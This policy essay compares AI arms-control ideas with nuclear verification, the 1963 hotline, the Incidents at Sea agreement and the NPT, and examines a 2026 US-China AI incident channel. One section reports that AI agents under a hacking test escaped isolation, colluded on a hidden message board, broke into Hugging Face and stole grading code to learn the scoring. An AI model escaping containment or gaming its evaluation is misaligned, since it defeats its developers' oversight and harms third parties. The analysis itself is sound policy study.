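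An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another watches, and inspections improve the watcher's chance of noticing. This chance must be high enough to deter cheating, and the minimum is higher if arming would succeed quickly or greatly shift the balance of power. There is also a maximum, above which the watcher would know so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections can work only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If spies and satellites already give the watcher that minimum chance, the two states don't need inspections.

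In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, even if a cheater could quickly acquire a decisive weapon. The inspecting side would know about the cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal, and until then both sides would have saved the cost of arming. For AI, this would mean that the prospect of a decisive lead does not by itself rule out an agreement, and that what inspectors learn by accident would matter more.

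The result depends on two assumptions that fit AI badly. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a pure cost, whereas companies train AI models to make money. In a footnote they discuss a similar case between the world wars, when the powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the economic sacrifice. They also assume that neither side can arm much before the other has time to respond. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, even immediate detection might come too late.

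### Battleships, palaces and satellites

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods. One is the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Monitoring an air force would have meant inspecting the factories that made civilian planes. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it did not want France to discover what the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard".

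Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, which had also been responsible for hiding the weapons. Saddam had good reason to fear the inspections, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents plot against him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war if Iraq could have proved it had disarmed without endangering Saddam. That seems too strong, because it assumes that American leaders wanted disarmament more than a new government in Baghdad.

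A better comparison is the United States' 1964 proposal to freeze the number of missiles on both sides, with inspections that even its own officials disliked. Those talks failed, but the United States and the Soviet Union reached a similar agreement in 1972, after satellites had made inspections unnecessary. Satellite images showed launchers but not the missiles inside them, so negotiators limited launchers. The missile balance had also changed by then. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers.

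The three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very large arms races, but this figure doesn't show how much of the spending safer inspection would have prevented. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must want a deal before the problem of proving compliance matters. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible.

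### A bigger prize needs more inspection

A small calculation shows how the temptation to cheat affects the amount of inspection needed. The numbers are only an illustration. Let *b* be the value to a country of mutual restraint, *g* its gain from cheating undetected, *c* its loss if caught, and *p* the probability that inspectors catch it. A country that complies gets *b*. One that cheats can expect (1 − *p*)*g* − *pc*. Compliance therefore pays when

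*p* ≥ (*g* − *b*) / (*g* + *c*).

With *b* fixed at 2, the required probability varies as follows.

| Gain from undetected cheating (*g*) | Penalty if caught (*c*) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 96 | 0.50 |

When the gain from cheating rises from 10 to 100, inspectors must catch violations about 92% of the time instead of half the time. A much heavier penalty would lower the required detection rate, but only if the threat is believable. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) criticizes Washington for usually avoiding confrontation with countries that break arms agreements, in order to protect the negotiating process. If a potential cheater expects this, the effective penalty is close to zero.

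A decisive AI lead would also make punishment harder, since the cheater might soon be too powerful to punish. Inspectors would then have to detect the cheating before the cheater finished training the model. Similarly, Daley writes that monitoring "provides information, not a warning" if inspectors discover a prohibited run only after someone has copied the model.

The prospect of such a lead would raise the minimum amount of inspection an agreement needs and probably lower the maximum the parties would accept. To catch 92% of secret training runs, inspectors might need detailed access to data centres and the work done there. But a leading laboratory's methods are most valuable when a small improvement could decide the race. The leader would fear giving those methods away, and the laggard would fear showing how far behind it was. Each could reasonably demand more access to the other than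 it would allow in return.

### Declaring large training runs

In Daley's reference case, the United States and China must declare training runs above a compute threshold. This is a relatively modest requirement, since neither country has to stop training. Each gets warning of what the other is doing, which should reduce the risk of a sudden and expensive reaction to a surprise. An undeclared run above the threshold would break the agreement, and the two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what its consequences would be. Other countries that host chips or cloud services would also have to cooperate.

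A separate paper from NIPP calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that negotiators can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability whose strategic importance comes from competition over inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a reasonable objection to a treaty limiting how many models a country may have, but a weaker one to Daley's proposal, which measures one of those inputs and sets no caps.

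The proposal still faces Coe and Vaynman's problem, which is the basis of Daley's first warning. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, and what data passes between them. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were, and which sites were used for military or intelligence work.

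How much inspectors learn by accident depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), which Daley cites, compares missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large and fixed in place, and it has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may sit in a factory full of legitimate commercial secrets. A cluster of AI chips is about as easy to spot as a silo but has as many uses as a fermenter. Outsiders may therefore find the building easily but still need intrusive access to tell whether the work inside breaks the rules.

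Daley's second warning is that better monitoring can also mean better spying, and the third is that politicians decide how much verification is adequate. For a compute threshold, they would have to decide how small an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and how to add up the parts of a run split between several companies. They would also have to decide when the threshold was out of date, because training methods become more efficient and some models gain abilities by reasoning longer when they answer, without a new training run. Opponents of the agreement could present each possible evasion as proof that verification was hopeless, much as opponents of the test ban did with decoupling.

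According to Daley, these problems make one another worse. A country that fears spying supplies less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents then use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

The cycle is plausible, but governments have sometimes broken out of it. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. When a deal became likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. The CIA advised dropping inspections, and the government settled for much narrower access, including a sensor outside one Soviet missile factory. Reciprocity might also lead American hawks to demand less inspection in an AI agreement, since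 American laboratories have at least as many secrets to protect as Chinese ones.

### AI as the inspector's tool

AI could help monitor an AI agreement. A model could compare satellite images, electricity use and chip records from thousands of sites, and pick out the few that inspectors should visit. Governments might then check more while intruding less. Coe and Vaynman suspect that electronic surveillance and satellite images explain why most arms agreements date from the later twentieth century. If AI made outside monitoring good enough, rivals might do without inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972.

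The same analysis could also reveal much more than the parties had agreed to share. Suppose each laboratory sent the inspectorate only a weekly total of the computing power it had used. One total would reveal little, but a year of them could show how often the laboratory began new experiments and how often its equipment broke down. Combined with job advertisements, publications and shipping records, they might show when its next model was due. Daley points out that a country must also consider what a rival could later learn from the stored data with better AI. No government can estimate that well, so each has reason to assume the worst and withhold data that would be harmless today.

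Some of this spying would happen anyway. American and Chinese intelligence agencies can analyse satellite images of each other's territory and read each other's job advertisements whether or not they sign a treaty. An agreement should count as risky only to the extent that the data supplied under it add to what the agencies already know. The risk is therefore smaller than it first appears, but some remains, because an accurate official figure can be what an analyst needs to interpret rougher evidence.

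Automated analysis could also produce false alarms. Coe and Vaynman leave these out of their main model but note that they make a deal harder to sustain, because a country may be punished even when it complies. In the illustration above, if a quarter of honest countries were wrongly accused and received the full penalty of 6, the expected value of complying would fall from 2 to zero (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6). Inspectors would therefore need time to investigate an AI system's alerts before anyone acted on them, and they might not have that time in a fast-moving race.

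### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

The most direct answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem is a method of inspection that reveals only whether a country is complying. Neutral inspectors could in principle do this by seeing everything and reporting only violations. But both sides would have to trust them to be impartial and to keep out spies, and the UN inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

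Cryptography might reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data centre could use one to prove that a training run stayed below the threshold. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts such privacy-preserving methods among the preparations that AI agreements would need. Coe and Vaynman's result suggests that, if these methods worked perfectly, negotiators could make inspection thorough enough to counter the temptation to cheat without making inspection more dangerous.

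Methods for limiting what inspections reveal do not work perfectly yet. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but this is a long way from building a system that could resist a hostile government. He proposes a standard called "filterability", under which the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and experts should test how much information leaks when someone combines many reports.

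Cryptographic proofs have another limit that is harder to overcome with better mathematics. They can cover a declared data centre but not one that the country has hidden. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats the difficulty of proving negative claims as a separate challenge from the conflict between transparency and security, though it still considers verification potentially workable. An agreement would need some way to track the chips themselves as well as cryptographic reports. If the reports left a 10% chance of missing a secret run, Washington and Beijing would still have to decide whether to accept that risk.

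### Planning for the worst

Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They recognise that this is difficult, because the more serious the possible consequences, the harder it is for officials to put the worst case aside. Fear of a Soviet first strike persisted in American planning, and governments now worry about losing control of a superintelligence or about a rival crossing some threshold first. But a government that rejects an imperfect agreement still has to guess what its rival is doing, with even less information.

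The earlier illustration shows how much assuming the worst case can distort a judgment about inspection. Suppose cheating has a 5% chance of bringing a decisive lead, worth 100, and otherwise brings a gain of 10. The average gain is 14.5, so inspectors need to catch about 61% of violations. If officials treat the decisive lead as certain, they will demand 92%. Even a 50% chance of a decisive lead raises the requirement to 87%. The amount of inspection needed therefore depends heavily on how likely a decisive lead is, and people in the AI community who expect AI to speed up its own development would reject 5% as far too low. The inspecting government also has to guess what its rival believes, since a country may cheat to pursue a lead it could never have achieved.

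Daley suggests testing the possible evasions before negotiators take fixed positions. Experts from both countries could try to hide a training run from the proposed monitoring system and publish how often they succeeded, without explaining how. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It developed and tested monitoring methods for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted them. That treaty covered the underground tests that negotiators had left out in 1963. AI experts would need to work much faster and revise their findings often, because an evasion that fails this year might succeed with next year's training methods.

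## The 1963 hotline, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and the US-China AI incident channel

In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to set up a direct line between their capitals. It took them about six months to reach, while their test ban talks were stuck on inspections. The agreement avoided that dispute because it didn't require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Diplomats call this kind of step a confidence-building measure, because it reduces misunderstanding without limiting arms. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a confidence-building measure for AI.

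### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. By the end of the crisis he was announcing his decisions on Moscow radio to save time.

The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Written messages gave leaders time to think and translators time to work. Each government had to keep its end running continuously and deliver any message promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour.

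The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

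The *Liberty* message is good evidence that the hotline was useful, but nobody knows whether Moscow would have misread the aircraft without it. The hotline also could not ensure that messages were true. When President Carter used it to protest the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops. Carter said publicly that this was false.

### Rules for ships that get too close

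In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days in May 1967. The two navies began talks in October 1971 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to stay out of the way of the other side's formations, signal their intentions, and refrain from aiming guns or missiles at passing ships in mock attacks. Each government also had to warn sailors and pilots, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that might endanger them. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review incidents. The agreement didn't limit the number of ships or set a minimum distance between them.

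The US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that there were far fewer incidents than in the 1960s and early 1970s. In a study that year, Sean Lynn-Jones called the Incidents at Sea Agreement "a quiet success for arms control". Better relations in the 1970s and the Soviet navy's growing experience far from home probably helped too. But the rules did not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

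The Incidents at Sea Agreement had the advantage that both navies were present at every incident, often with cameras, so each could see for itself whether the other had broken the rules.

### When China did not pick up

American officials have found it much harder to reach Chinese leaders in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for about a week to take President Clinton's call. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to him. In February 2023 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese government declined, and later said the United States had not created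 the right atmosphere for a call.

The equipment worked in these cases. Chinese officials tend to treat contact as something a rival earns by behaving well, and some have argued that safety arrangements encourage American patrols near China. An officer who answers may also have nothing to say until the party leadership decides its position. But Mark Milley, the top American general, did reach his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021, when American officials worried that China feared an American attack.

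An AI channel would therefore be most likely to fail in the kind of crisis the two governments want it for. It might work better for incidents that embarrass neither government, or that both want to contain before the public hears about them.

### The September 2026 agreement

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, a few days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal from these talks for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

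The two governments then published almost identical statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology AI, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to use President Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The difference is harmless as long as both names mean AI in general, but it could matter once officials have to define an incident, because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people.

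The September summit also sped up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify an alert on the AI channel and what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the public statements did not name anyone to staff the channel or explain what would follow an alert.

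| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | Whenever a leader chooses | After an incident, or before a dangerous exercise | "Incidents", undefined in public |
| Who runs it | Permanent operators in both capitals | The two navies | Not announced |
| Regular practice | Hourly tests | Yearly review | A dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Limits on weapons or AI | None | None | None |
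| Verification | None | Each side sees the other's ships | None |
| Enforcement | None | Complaints between navies | None |

### What the November meeting produced

In a speech on 10 November, reported by *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also said that they had agreed on the direct channel, although Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

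Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The American and Chinese accounts of the result differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but presents human control of AI as something Xi called for.

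A promise about military decisions would go further than the 2024 promise by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But both governments had accepted the principle in 2024, whereas Bessent is so far the only source for the broader version. The evidence is weaker still for the agreement on general AI safety guardrails reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent mentioned other safeguards only as part of the agreement on military use, and the Chinese account reports no agreement on safeguards at all. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) instead reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

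Neither government's account of the Shenzhen meeting adds a threshold for alerts on the incident channel or an office to receive them. The meeting took place three days after Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), expected both sides to start with easier subjects such as farm trade. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

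### Lonergan's case for a lower standard

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the US-China AI incident channel should be judged as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so lower the risk that they escalate by accident. The channel would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no verification or enforcement. Although the two governments are competing hard, both have some reason to want it. Both worry about AI affecting decisions on nuclear weapons, and China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation.

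This seems like the right standard. The hotline didn't limit anything either, and few people call it a failure for that reason. Even a government that expects to win the AI race can want to avoid an accidental war.

The 2026 arrangement does not yet meet even this lower standard. The 1963 memorandum specified where the terminals would be and what each government had to do with a message. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. The Soviet and American navies formed such a habit through their yearly reviews. A US-China dialogue could build one too if the same technical staff kept attending and neither government cancelled the meetings whenever relations soured. China suspended several sets of military talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

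### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents, building on the work of others, also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

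Both companies are American, so Washington had nothing to explain to Beijing. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, engineers there would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from a leading American company, and would have had no way to see that the agents were taking a test.

OpenAI held the records that could explain this, and the US government would have depended on the company to share them. A warning would have had to pass from OpenAI's engineers to its management, then to the US government, and then to Beijing. The new channel covers only the last step. Lawyers might slow the earlier ones, since a company that reports an incident may supply evidence against itself. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A law requiring companies to report incidents within hours would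 help, and outside evaluators working inside laboratories might notice trouble sooner.

Washington could not have given a full explanation in time. METR's account of the agents' motives came out the month after the attack, and software agents can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. Washington might still have sent a short message within hours, saying that the intrusion came from a company's test, that the government had not ordered it, and that the company was shutting it down. Johnson sent a similar message about the *Liberty*. But he commanded the aircraft and knew their orders, while an American president in 2026 would have been passing on a company's assurance about agents that had already escaped its control.

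Beijing would also have good reason to doubt the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same denial. Washington could make its denial more believable by including information that helped the victim, such as the accounts the agents were using and the weaknesses they had found. A real attacker would be reluctant to reveal that. The two governments could agree now on what such a message should contain.

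Perry World House thinks people often overstate the speed of AI as an obstacle to agreements, because agreements only need to keep up with how fast armed forces absorb the technology, which is slowly. This is a good argument about military uses of AI, but it doesn't help much with an incident like this one, which didn't require any army to adopt the technology.

Bessent wants each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. But many leading Chinese models have public weights, so if a criminal in a third country used a copy of one in an attack, Beijing might know less about it than the victim did.

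Rules of conduct like those of 1972 might prevent some incidents. Laboratories could keep tests of hacking ability off live networks, and governments could tell each other in advance about the largest tests. But a captain who ignored the 1972 rules had to answer to an admiral. For AI, such rules can work only as well as the developer's own controls, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that was supposed to contain them.

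### Helping a rival make its AI safer

Bessent's promise to exchange testing practices goes beyond warning each other, because it means helping a rival avoid accidents. Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, studies when the United States gave this kind of help with nuclear weapons, comparing its decisions about the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. Ding finds that these decisions depended largely on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other.

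Rival countries can share simple safety ideas without much trust. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without a code from setting off the bomb. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of the idea. Sharing more complex systems requires engineers from both countries to work together, because much of the necessary knowledge is practical and unwritten. This contact can also reveal how the weapons work. American and Russian laboratories worked together in this way in the 1990s, when relations were unusually good, but the United States declined to help China with locks in the same decade.

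The country receiving help may be suspicious too. After 2001 Pakistan accepted American training and equipment to guard its arsenal, but its officers feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons. A Chinese laboratory would have the same worry about American software for monitoring its models.

Much AI safety knowledge is of the simple kind. OpenAI could use a published report to tell Chinese developers how its agents got round their isolation, and it wouldn't have to hand over a model. Perry World House notes that commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public, which makes them easier to put into an agreement than secret military programmes. Systems for monitoring a model's reasoning or protecting its weights from theft are closer to the complex kind, because engineers would have to adapt them to a particular model and might learn a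 lot about it in the process. Lim and Kok describe American accusations of AI theft as part of the mistrust between the two countries, so this sort of cooperation looks unlikely soon.

Some safety knowledge is also risky to share. A good test of whether a model can break into a power grid helps a developer train one that can. Lonergan points out that the Chinese government sees AI risk partly as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. Techniques that keep a model from helping terrorists could also keep it from discussing forbidden politics. American officials would have to decide which techniques they were willing to see used for censorship, although laboratories have already published many of them.

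## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear safeguards and the control of AI chips

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) asked most countries to forgo nuclear weapons while five others kept theirs. It took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. Several AI proposals copy its bargain, with advanced chips taking the place of plutonium and enriched uranium.

### The bargain

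The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give anyone else nuclear weapons or help in making them. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to let the IAEA check their civilian nuclear material.

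In return, Article IV promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. This commitment is much looser than the one made by the countries without nuclear weapons, because it has no deadline and no inspections. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

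In 1963 Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit for the low number. Emery-Xu and colleagues stress that the great powers made non-proliferation a central part of their foreign policy, protecting countries that complied and threatening those that did not.

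### How to count plutonium

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear plants and the material in each one, and the operators record everything that arrives and leaves. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They compare the records with what they find:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

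Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 89 kg, the missing kilogram may be stuck in the pipes, or somebody may have taken it. Large plants are the hardest to audit, because a 1% measurement error at a plant that handles 800 kg a year is 8 kg.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, including an allowance for manufacturing losses. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US research group, an advisory body proposed the numerical goals for detection, which are still in use, as provisional guidelines in 1977.

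Inspectors also have to notice missing material before a country can make it into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a prepared country could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. It estimates one to three months for spent reactor fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore visit stores of separated plutonium much more often than stores of fresh reactor fuel. Even so, a country with plutonium metal could finish the components between two monthly visits, so safeguards can't guarantee early discovery. They deter partly by making it likely.

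The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a country could cheat, including falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. It also distinguishes "abrupt" diversion, in which a country takes a bomb's worth of material at once, from "protracted" diversion, in which it takes a little at a time.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

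Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they already visited. One of the programme's methods, electromagnetic separation, dated from the Manhattan Project and was so inefficient that few outsiders expected anyone to use it. Iraq had also bought equipment from European companies, much of which had ordinary industrial uses.

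Inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to fix this, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol. A country that accepts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places. The agency needs this information and access to reach what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

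Countries have been slow to accept additional protocols. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 182 countries had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of them also had additional protocols. Of those 137, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75. For another 61, it could vouch only for the nuclear material they had declared.

Exporting countries tightened their rules too. The NPT already forbade members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards applied to the material. After India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter terms. In 1992, in response to Iraq's purchases, the group added controls on industrial equipment that could help build a bomb.

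All this depended on favourable conditions. Governments ran or licensed the plants, and the dangerous material was hard to make and easy to weigh. Most members had never been close to building a bomb, so they did not fear losing a race. The physics of a bomb also stayed the same during the six years between the discoveries in Iraq and a new protocol. Little of this depended on citizens' leverage over their rulers.

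### Three versions for AI

Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have, like Hassabis, called for an international agency on the scale of the IAEA, according to AI Frontiers. Such an agency might track chips through the supply chain or monitor every training run above a compute threshold. But the IAEA does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency with the same mandate would inspect nearly everyone except the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI. To inspect those two, it would need authority that the great powers have never given the IAEA.

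*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of countries led by the United States and its democratic allies. The name comes from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear energy. Members would regulate the most capable AI systems at home, share the benefits with poorer members, and keep dangerous systems away from countries outside the club. A central organisation would set standards and evaluate how well governments applied them. A member that broke the rules could be expelled, which would cut it off from advanced chips and software.

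The "NPT+" proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues is closer to the original treaty. A few countries would have the most advanced AI and agree on norms for using it. They would deny it to everyone else, mainly through export controls, and compensate the excluded countries. The leading countries would not have to open their laboratories to each other, which makes the arrangement easier to start but leaves them free to keep racing each other.

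| | NPT | Chips for Peace | NPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading countries give | Help with nuclear energy, a promise to negotiate disarmament | Safety rules for their own companies, a share of the benefits | Limits on how they use AI, access to its benefits |
| Leading countries get | Fewer new nuclear rivals | Fewer unregulated competitors | Fewer new AI powers, little inspection of themselves |
| Other countries give | The right to build a bomb, access for inspectors | Safety rules at home, cooperation on export controls | The right to develop the most advanced AI |
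| Other countries get | Reactors, training and knowledge | Subsidised models, computing capacity or cash | Use of AI on the leaders' servers, economic help |
| Main penalty | Loss of supplies, referral to the UN Security Council | Expulsion and loss of chips | Export controls and pressure |

O'Keefe's version has the fairest terms, because the leading countries would have to regulate their own companies from the start. But he admits that it works best if private companies do most of the development, since a government may go easy on its own military projects. He also leaves open whether China could join. If China stayed out, the club would mainly restrain countries already fairly friendly to the United States.

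Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ would be enough only if the temptation to take dangerous risks fades as AI improves. It faded with nuclear weapons because another warhead was worth little to either superpower once both could survive an attack and retaliate. If a more powerful model always brings a large advantage, a small club would only reduce the number of countries taking risks.

### Would everyone else accept the deal?

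A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still run its own reactors. A country that gave up advanced chips would depend on a foreign company's servers, and the supplier could cut off its access during a dispute. Sharing the chips or model weights would be more generous, but a government could then take them and leave the agreement. O'Keefe recognises this problem but offers no solution yet. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem with North Korea, although a country that keeps a reactor still needs fuel and spare parts.

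Countries also give up more by restricting AI than by restricting nuclear technology. According to AI Frontiers, nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that if an economy runs on the same chips that can train advanced AI, restricting them will be difficult or impossible.

The NPT shows how resentment builds when leading countries postpone their side of a bargain. In May 2026 its five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, after failures in 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded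 nuclear facilities. The five nuclear-weapon states, which otherwise agreed on little, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired in February without a successor, as Perry World House notes.

The review conference's failure to reach consensus is a warning, but the treaty remains in force and inspections do not depend on the conference. In the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu says it is wrong for nuclear-armed states to expect others to keep their promises while neglecting their own. The next conference is in 2031. For AI, it would be wise to set deadlines and measurable goals for the leading countries' obligations, and to promise that declaring a data centre will not expose it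 to attack.

### An amount that keeps shrinking

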